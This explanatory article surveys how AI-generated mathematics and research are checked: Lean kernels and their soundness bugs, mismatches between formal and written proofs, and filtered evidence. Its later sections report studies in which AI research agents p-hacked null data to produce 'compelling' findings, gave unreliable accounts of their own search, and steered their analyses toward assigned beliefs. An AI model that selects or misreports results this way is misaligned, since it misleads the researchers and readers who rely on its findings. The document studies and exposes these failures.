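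Individual prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a checker that rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts found fault would reject too many correct proofs to be useful. The researchers therefore made a second set of prompts with a voting rule. The checker runs a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one collection of proofs, this raised the smallest Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which its repeated verdicts agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%.

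For olympiad problems, a small model with varied instructions can check proofs about as well as a leading model from early 2026 with ordinary instructions. Neither is good enough to settle whether a long proof is valid, because small miss rates add up quickly over many steps. The study doesn't show that small models could check research mathematics, where a checker may have to know whether the author has stated a cited theorem correctly.

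### AI checks on a 940-page human proof

In November 2026 people used AI to check a draft proof of the *generalised Riemann hypothesis* that no AI had helped to write. The hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, to a wider family of functions. On 20 November, the day an AI proof was announced, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, which was written by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at the same university.

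Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Vakil released the draft a year earlier than planned, when another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. According to the news agency IANS (2026), Vakil said that mathematicians couldn't accept the proof until someone had resolved these problems.

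A reported problem isn't necessarily an error. When AI checkers review research papers, they raise many objections that match no known mistake. Several people reported problems using different models, which is some evidence of an error, but different models can share the same misunderstanding. Masullo or another specialist has to examine each objection, which is much less work than reading 940 pages with no idea where to look.

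## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Human and AI readers sometimes miss a gap in a proof because they fill it in without noticing. Lean can't do this, because it accepts only inferences that match its rules. But Lean verifies only the formal statement in the file, which may differ from the one people have in mind, and Lean itself can have bugs. Mathematicians ran into both problems in 2026.

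### How Lean checks a proof

Lean represents each statement as a *type* and each proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean checks that the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't multiply a number by a word.

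This complete Lean theorem says that "A and B" implies "B and A":

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The statement comes before the sign `:=`. The last four lines are *tactics*, commands that change what the author still has to prove.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | Assumes "A and B" and names this assumption h | B and A |
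| `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | B; A |
| `exact h.2` | Proves B with the second half of h | A |
| `exact h.1` | Proves A with the first half of h | None |

Tactics build a proof object in the background, as *ProofBridge* (2025) explains. Here it is `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, a function that takes the pair h and swaps its halves. Lean passes the object to the kernel, which works out its type and compares that with the statement. If the object were `fun h => ⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, it would prove only that "A and B" implies "A and B", and the kernel would reject it.

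Some proofs need only a calculation. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and it defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + next(m) = next(n + m). The kernel checks the one-word proof `rfl` of 2 + 2 = 4 by applying these rules and confirming that both sides come out the same, and the same proof fails for 2 + 2 = 5 because the two sides differ.

The tactics themselves don't have to be trustworthy, because a bad proof object has the wrong type whichever tactics built it.

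Long proofs rely on Mathlib, a shared library that people have built since 2017. Anyone can cite a Mathlib theorem without proving it again. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

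Lean's rules also have to be consistent. Earlier researchers had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when an extended version of standard set theory is. The extended theory assumes that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes, which are too large for the standard axioms to prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that Lean's logic and the extended theory prove exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who trusts the extended theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic, although the program could still apply that logic incorrectly.

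### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone who hears that Lean has confirmed a theorem, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

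Buzzard illustrates the first question with this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because a statement doesn't have to be true, but it rejects any attempted proof of the statement.

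A person who knows Lean can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

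Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. If someone had defined one of the groups on the list incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. However, this reasoning only helps with errors that make a statement false. A successful proof doesn't reveal errors that make a statement easier to prove, such as defining "finite simple group" too narrowly.

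*The Footprint Moved*, from a small website called Artificial Wasteland, asks Buzzard's questions about the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, although the mathematics in them hadn't changed.

Compiling a large proof can also be difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

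The third question is necessary because code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Authors can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which produces a warning but not an error, or add whatever they need as a new axiom. Sonny built seven tiny files in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* to show which problems different checks catch. All seven compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and, in another, 1 counts as a prime number.

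| What the file does | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses a definition or type | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| Adds an axiom or leaves a placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms that the theorem relies on |
| Bypasses the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again on the compiled file |
| Honestly proves that 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | Nothing to expose |

The first row matters most because no kernel can help with it. For example, a file could redefine the plus sign and then correctly prove "2 + 2 = 5" about the new operation.

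### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics on 6 October 2026 raised the first question on a large scale. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers about 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) instead describes the 372 as "groups" of results, and adds that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems.

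If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. This figure is a rough guide to how often the model succeeds, but it leaves out how many wrong proofs OpenAI rejected before publication.

The three papers with the sign error, which OpenAI withdrew within a day, had no Lean code. Formalisation prevents this kind of mistake, because Lean's kernel rejects a proof whose conclusion depends on a wrong sign.

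Buzzard's figures for the papers that did have Lean code don't quite agree. He says around 45% of the 722 papers came with some, which would be about 325, but later refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. Perhaps some theorems have more than one paper, though he doesn't say so. In about 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but it isn't the conjecture. He also points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems, and he has the impression that the company published before some formalisations were finished.

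The code for the other 252 or so at least states the main theorem. Buzzard saw no reason to think they would fail the remaining tests, but as of November nobody had run all of them systematically.

### What happens if the kernel has a bug?

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It had no placeholders for unproved steps and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong.

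Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause of the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's users can define new kinds of objects, and these definitions can have parameters. In certain complicated definitions, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them. An ill-formed expression in one of these parameters could go undetected, and someone could then use it to prove a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the kernel would have accepted a proof of anything.

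Three days after Kumar's file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. Only code that bypassed Lean's usual checks and sent its definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, so ordinary proofs were unaffected.

More worryingly, a second program had also accepted the disproof. It was a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in another programming language, and it had an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof program Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that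 the main kernel had missed.

De Moura replied that the false proof had needed two different bugs in two programs, so the second checker had still made cheating harder. Better evidence for his side came soon after, when an OpenAI researcher used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. That partly answers Paulson's challenge, although these were bugs found by a deliberate search, not errors in a published proof.

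Bugs outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean extracts pieces of text, which allowed a very short, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem to appear on screen with Lean's marks of approval. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

#### Checkers with their own proofs

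After the July bug, Joachim Breitner tried to write a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner found it too slow for practical use. The alternative was to prove once, in advance, that a checker would never accept a contradiction.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche, a proof checker, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains a structure in which all the theorems are true. No structure makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept one. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

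The proof has limits:

- It assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. By a famous theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so a proof of this kind has to assume something.
- Lean's official kernel checked it. A kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through.
- It covers con-leche's method, but not the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program.

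To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Lean's software and Rust's are very unlikely to have exactly the same bug. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included both of these checkers, along with nanoda and one other, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

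None of these checkers can tell whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the day Vakil posted Masullo's draft, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, with no readable paper explaining the argument.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that is closely connected to the pattern of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2.

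Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The details matter here, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula −2(n + 1) correctly excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the statement would not exclude −2 and would be false. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

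Mathematicians and Lean developers immediately began checking the proof. Many of the results below come from Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a page posted the same day. The rest come from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities.

| Buzzard's question | What people checked | Result |
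|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Whether the proof used Mathlib's definition, and whether its 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones | Yes, byte for byte |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 of the library's files | No errors, and dozens of people reported the same |
| Does it prove that statement? | The theorem against a separate file containing only the statement, using two independent tools | Exact match |
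| | The axioms that the proof relies on | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers | All accepted it |

Some checks needed adjustments. One checker, lean4lean, ran out of its allotted steps on five of the files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported it and checked the proof in just over three minutes.

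Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the fault that Ilunga describes. It therefore mattered that several checkers worked from an exported file, which contained the proof objects but no code that could interfere with a checker.

On 21 November, about a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

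Claude helped produce the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. This would be a serious weakness if the case for the proof depended on Claude's judgement. But nanoda and lean4lean come from other developers, the official kernel is older than any of these models, and many people compiled the code themselves. The theorem could be wrong only if all of these programs missed a flaw, a short definition that experts had studied contained a mistake, or set theory were inconsistent.

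The checks therefore establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true about as firmly as mathematicians can establish anything of this size. They also cover four other theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. But they don't show which of the proof's nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems contain new ideas and which are routine, or whether a much shorter proof exists. In their statement, the communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas. To do that, mathematicians will have to find those ideas in the code.

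### Does a Lean proof confirm the written one?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may not confirm the written proof it appears with, though people often assume it does.

Researchers wrote a false proof of a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean code that compiles. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the new proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original written proof is still wrong.

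This can easily happen because AI systems usually translate a proof by using the written version as a guide and revising their Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so a version that repairs or replaces the original argument without any notice counts as a success. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Their main example is a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof together. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

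The written proof and the Lean proof differ in Lemma 8.6, which limits how large a certain function and its first m derivatives can be. The written lemma requires bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest results in the Lean code require m + 5, so they are weaker and don't confirm the lemma as written. In a second example, about fluid pressure, the two proofs reach different bounds by different arguments.

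Neither difference shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is. The paper's short argument for four extra derivatives appears to work. It writes the function as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Each extra derivative shrinks the bound on a wave by a factor of about |k|, and another part of the calculation loses one such factor. Four derivatives therefore leave terms of size about 1/|k|³. There are roughly r pairs at distance r from zero, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean code seems to use one more derivative than it needs.

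Doubts about the written proof and doubts about the theorem therefore need different evidence. If someone found a mistake in Lemma 8.6, the paper would need correcting, but the Lean proof would still support the theorem because it doesn't use that version of the lemma. The Lean proof wouldn't support the theorem if the formal statement had a mistake, even if the written proof was correct.

The written proof still matters, because it is what most mathematicians will read and build on. Someone who uses the four-derivative estimate in another paper can't cite the Lean code to support it, but they could safely use the five-derivative version.

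There is a separate dispute about whether OpenAI proved the theorem people wanted. Hales calls the result "forced blowup" because an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what the question should have been.

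Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem of matching the two proofs, because someone would then have to check the new translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop), which no program can solve for every case. Their argument rules out a perfect general method for translating proofs, but people can still compare one paper with one Lean file, and AI can help. GPT-6 Astra identified the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in about three minutes, although the researchers had told it which lemma to suspect.

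*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for Lean versions of Euclid's *Elements*. In a *faithful* formal proof, each step must correspond to a particular sentence of the written proof, in the same order, and use only what the written proof allows at that point. Lean can check that such a proof is valid, but a person or an AI has to judge whether each step matches its sentence. This matching can reveal mistakes that a looser translation would hide. In Euclid's case, these included a reference to the wrong proposition.

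### Checking single steps of a written proof in Lean

Other researchers use Lean to check individual steps of a written argument. The system in Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *Safe*, takes each step of an AI's solution and asks a language model to write a Lean statement saying that the step is valid. If the solution changes one inequality into another, for example, the Lean statement has the first as its premise and the second as its conclusion. Another AI then tries to prove it. Each step gets one of four labels:

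- It needs no check, because it only repeats or summarises something.
- The translation into Lean failed.
- Lean accepted a proof.
- The translation worked, but the AI found no proof.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 30,809 statements from solutions to school competition problems, and the AI proved 81.2% of them. In the other cases, the step may have been wrong, the AI may have mistranslated a good step, or the proof may have been too hard for it to find. Even when the AI proved a statement, the original step may still be wrong, since the translation may differ from it.

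Because the labels are unreliable, Safe combines them into a score, adds the score of a process reward model, and uses the total to choose among five solutions. On 500 competition problems, GPT-4o's first answer was right 76.9% of the time. Choosing with the reward model alone raised this to 79.8%, and Safe raised it to 80.4%. For a smaller model, DeepSeekMath, the corresponding figures were 40.8%, 49.7% and 52.4%. The gains are modest, the models are now old, and Safe made roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a reward model.

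*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the translation problem. The system looks for the first wrong step in a proof. It splits each step into smaller ones, records what the proof has assumed and still has to show at each point, and picks out suspicious steps. It then writes a Lean statement for each suspicious step and tries to prove it, or to disprove it if the step looks wrong.

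The proof has to be split into steps because a Lean proof of the whole result might bypass the error. Suppose a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c. If a does imply c, an AI may find a direct Lean proof that it does, even if the step from a to b is wrong.

Before FaithSieve uses a Lean result, a language model scores how faithful the Lean statement is to the original step. The score is

√(P × C) × H,

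where P measures whether the premises match, C whether the conclusion matches, and H whether the statement as a whole has the same meaning. Each is between 0 and 1. If the premises match perfectly but the conclusion has changed completely, C is 0 and so is the score. When a score is too low, the system rewrites the statement, and if that doesn't help, it treats the result as inconclusive.

The researchers tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs written by GPT-4o. Experts had marked the first error in each proof that had one. The table gives the share of proofs for which each version identified that exact step or correctly found no error.

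| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, without Lean | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full method | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full method without small steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Full method with a looser faithfulness check | 70.9% | 70.9% |

With GPT-5.4, loosening the faithfulness check made the system slightly worse than asking the model directly, because valid Lean proofs of the wrong statements cancelled out the benefit of using Lean. For the small Qwen model, most of the improvement came from splitting the proof into smaller steps rather than from Lean.

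On 200 university-level proofs, the full method with GPT-5.4 was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75% for asking the model directly. But a language model does the faithfulness check, so FaithSieve's verdict is less certain than the kernel's.

*ProofGap* (2026) turns this kind of task into a benchmark for AI provers, with 26,116 single steps from the solutions to 3,015 exercises. For each step, a model gets the earlier statements, without their proofs, and has to prove the next one. It also has to prove each whole exercise with no intermediate statements. Comparing results on the two tasks shows whether a model that can fill individual gaps can also find a complete proof.

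These methods work only where Lean can express the step. Liu and colleagues note that geometry and combinatorics are harder to translate than algebra, and Wang and colleagues say that the practical limit is largely what Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, contains. FaithSieve was right about all 40 university proofs in linear algebra but only 18 of the 30 in convex analysis. Mathlib's contents may not fully explain this gap, because GPT-5.4 without Lean also did worst on convex analysis.

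## Does step checking work for conclusions that are not proofs?

A valid proof stays valid no matter what else its reader learns. If A and B together imply C, then A, B and any further fact still imply C. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*, and arguments from evidence don't have it.

Suppose 70 of 100 patients who took a new drug recovered, compared with 50 of 100 who didn't take it. It's reasonable to conclude that the drug probably works. Then you learn that the doctors gave it mainly to younger patients. Both figures are still true, but they now support the conclusion much less.

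A reader who checks only the stated steps can't find this fault, because the missing fact isn't in any of them. Adding the premise "the two groups of patients were otherwise alike" would strengthen the argument, but someone would then have to establish that premise by finding out how the doctors chose the patients. So although a valid proof holds no matter where it came from, the way people gather and select evidence affects what it supports.

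In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the name *requirement of total evidence* to the rule that people should base their judgments of probability on all the relevant evidence they have.

### Six heads from twenty tosses

Someone tosses a coin 20 times and truthfully reports that six particular tosses came up heads. The reader knows the coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and initially considers these equally likely. What the report shows about the coin depends on how its author chose the six tosses.

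| How the author chose | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picked six tosses at random before looking at the results | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Looked for heads and stopped after listing six | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Listed every head | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |

In the first case, each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so six heads are 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. In the second, a coin that favours heads almost always gives at least six heads in 20 tosses, but a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time, so the report is only weak evidence that the coin favours heads. In the third, the other 14 tosses must have been tails, so the full result is only 2⁶/2¹⁴ = 1/256 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails.

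A checker with a video of the six tosses could confirm every statement in the report and still not know which way the coin is biased.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a coin with these two possible biases in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay about people who say only true things but don't say everything they know. *Filtered evidence* is evidence someone selected because it supports or opposes a particular conclusion.

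His companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer works for whichever box's owner pays more, which turns out to be box B's. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with true signs in its favour. The conclusion depended only on the payment, so it is no evidence about the diamond beyond what the payment reveals. By contrast, a curious person who lists all the signs before reaching a conclusion would have written something different if the signs had been different.

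The arguer's true statements can still be useful to a reader who knows how the arguer works. In the comments on his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggests that the reader's confidence in box B should rise with each new point and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the reader then knows there are no more points to come. A weak case from a skilled advocate can therefore count against the conclusion.

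Yudkowsky warns readers against using the idea of the clever arguer to dismiss any conclusion they dislike, since even a clever arguer may say something true, such as that the sun is shining. A reader who ignores everything opponents say is also filtering evidence.

### Choosing one analysis out of many

Researchers can use all their data and still filter the evidence by trying many analyses and reporting only one. A *p-value* is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Twenty independent tests on data with no real effects have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. If a paper reports only that result, a checker can rerun the analysis, get the same p-value and find nothing wrong.

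AI agents can run many analyses quickly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) created datasets with no real effects and asked four leading agents to produce a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

Their remedy requires rerunning the agent on many smaller samples of the same data. They compare how often it chooses the reported analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it chooses it overall. If the first rate is twice the second, the corrected p-value is twice the reported one, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

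The agents' own accounts of their work were unreliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. The method assumes that the agent's habits are stable, and it doesn't cover cases where a person changes the instructions after seeing some results.

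Prior beliefs can also affect the choice of analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents on both sides had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then reported one.

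The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but by the end their reports differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs. An anti-immigration agent treated a small negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while a pro-immigration agent saw essentially the same association, attributed it to differences between countries, and adjusted for them. Either choice can be defensible. A smaller gap between the sides remained even when the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

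An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two out of three human experts found no such error in 31. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the reports may be weaker than the totals suggest. They also saw only a summary of each final analysis, roughly what a published paper would contain, so they couldn't see the 99 models that the agent hadn't reported.

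Miao and colleagues suggest using many agents to sample the plausible analyses of a question and publishing the share whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one. It would be simpler for researchers to say how many analyses they tried. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys 24 AI research systems and finds that 67% disclose the number of attempts and how they selected the result.

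Literature searches raise the same problem. An agent that happens to start with a paper supporting a claim may search for similar ones and stop before it finds any that disagree. Its report can then be misleading even if every citation is accurate. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the documents an agent read to estimate what the whole collection supports, giving more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to pick. For a public research agent, this reduced the average error by 60% compared with averaging the documents it had read. On a set of medical questions, the reduction was only 9%. The method requires a fixed collection and a log of the search, so it can't be applied to a finished report alone.

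### What experts found when they audited AI research

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and reads related papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists had to reproduce each statement or find support for it themselves, without seeing the evidence Kosmos had cited.

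They judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted findings. The percentages imply that there were just 19 statements of this last kind, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%. Still, a scientific conclusion is usually an interpretation, and a checker who confirmed only the analyses and citations would miss errors in interpretation.

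In one of Kosmos's studies, its interpretation went further than the data. Kosmos examined chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found higher levels of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material, not making these molecules from scratch. But the data included only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Ruling out either route would require measuring how fast the cells were making the molecules.

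Mitchener and colleagues add that their audit didn't test whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tried a different kind of check on three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation, comparing the genes that Kosmos had picked with genes picked at random:

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. In the four available cell lines, 75.6% of random sets of five genes had at least as strong a relationship with the response. Nusrat and Nusrat rejected this hypothesis.
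- Kosmos named two genes that might predict responses in breast cancer cells. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
- A set of 12 genes predicted the return of prostate cancer better than most random sets, but the size of its effect was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat called this result uncertain.

Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as well supported, which may be too generous. About 39 of their 10,000 random genes did at least as well, so a system that searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation would probably find one. They also used the same data as Kosmos, and acknowledge that new data would be better. The evidence would be much stronger if CDO1 predicted the response in new cell lines.

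More recently, Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *ScientistCrew*, had two people check five complete AI-written papers by hand. Only one of the 618 numbers was wrong. The most common error, found in five sentences, was a claim broader than the study. For example, one paper said that wrongly labelled training data "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one type.

An AI auditor had approved that sentence because it was linked to a true statement about the type that the study did test. Nguyen and Bagci then made the auditor list what each study had not tested. With this change, the auditor caught four of the five sentences instead of three, but Nguyen and Bagci had written the new rules after seeing these errors.

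Numbers were less dependable when agents worked on open research problems and ran many experiments of their own. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the agent's files for the number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of these misplaced values.

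Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also checks whether the text surrounding a number matches the source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals. But it approved fewer than a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also fine.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which assess all the good studies on a medical question. Depending on the system, 94% to 100% of the conclusions contained at least one statement the review didn't support. Such a statement may still be true, but 56.3% of the conclusions from Google's AI Overview contained something the review contradicted.

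### Tracing a claim back to its source

An AI system may summarise documents, summarise the summaries, and then write an answer from those. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, argue that it isn't enough to detect an unsupported claim in the final answer, because users also need to know where it came from. Their method, VeriTrail, treats the whole process as a graph with a point for each piece of text and an arrow from each text to those written from it. It then works backwards:

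1. A language model splits the final answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a model looks at the texts just before the final answer and selects sentences that bear on it.
3. The model judges whether those sentences fully support the claim.
4. If they do, VeriTrail moves to the texts from which the selected sentences came, and repeats the process until it reaches the original documents.
5. If they don't, it checks more widely in case it missed something. It rejects the claim after a set number of failures in a row.

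A program confirms that every selected sentence really exists, so VeriTrail can't invent a quotation.

Microsoft's blog post about the *VeriTrail* method gives the example of an answer that claimed problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. An earlier text said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. VeriTrail did not find full support for the claim in two rounds of checking and traced the error to the final answer.

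The other claim was that US legislators had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced it through three layers of AI-generated text to a news article that quoted someone named Stein as saying that North Carolina was considering a cap on insulin prices. This shows that the claim came from the article, but not that Stein was right, and it can't show whether the system ignored other articles that would have changed the answer.

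VeriTrail did better than several other methods on long novels and collections of news articles. But it still relies on language models to select the relevant sentences and check whether they support the claim, and the models can make mistakes at either stage.

### Can scientific practice filter out hallucinations?

Some AI systems produce no argument to check. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, outputs positions for atoms. It sometimes predicts a neat structure for part of a protein that has no fixed shape.

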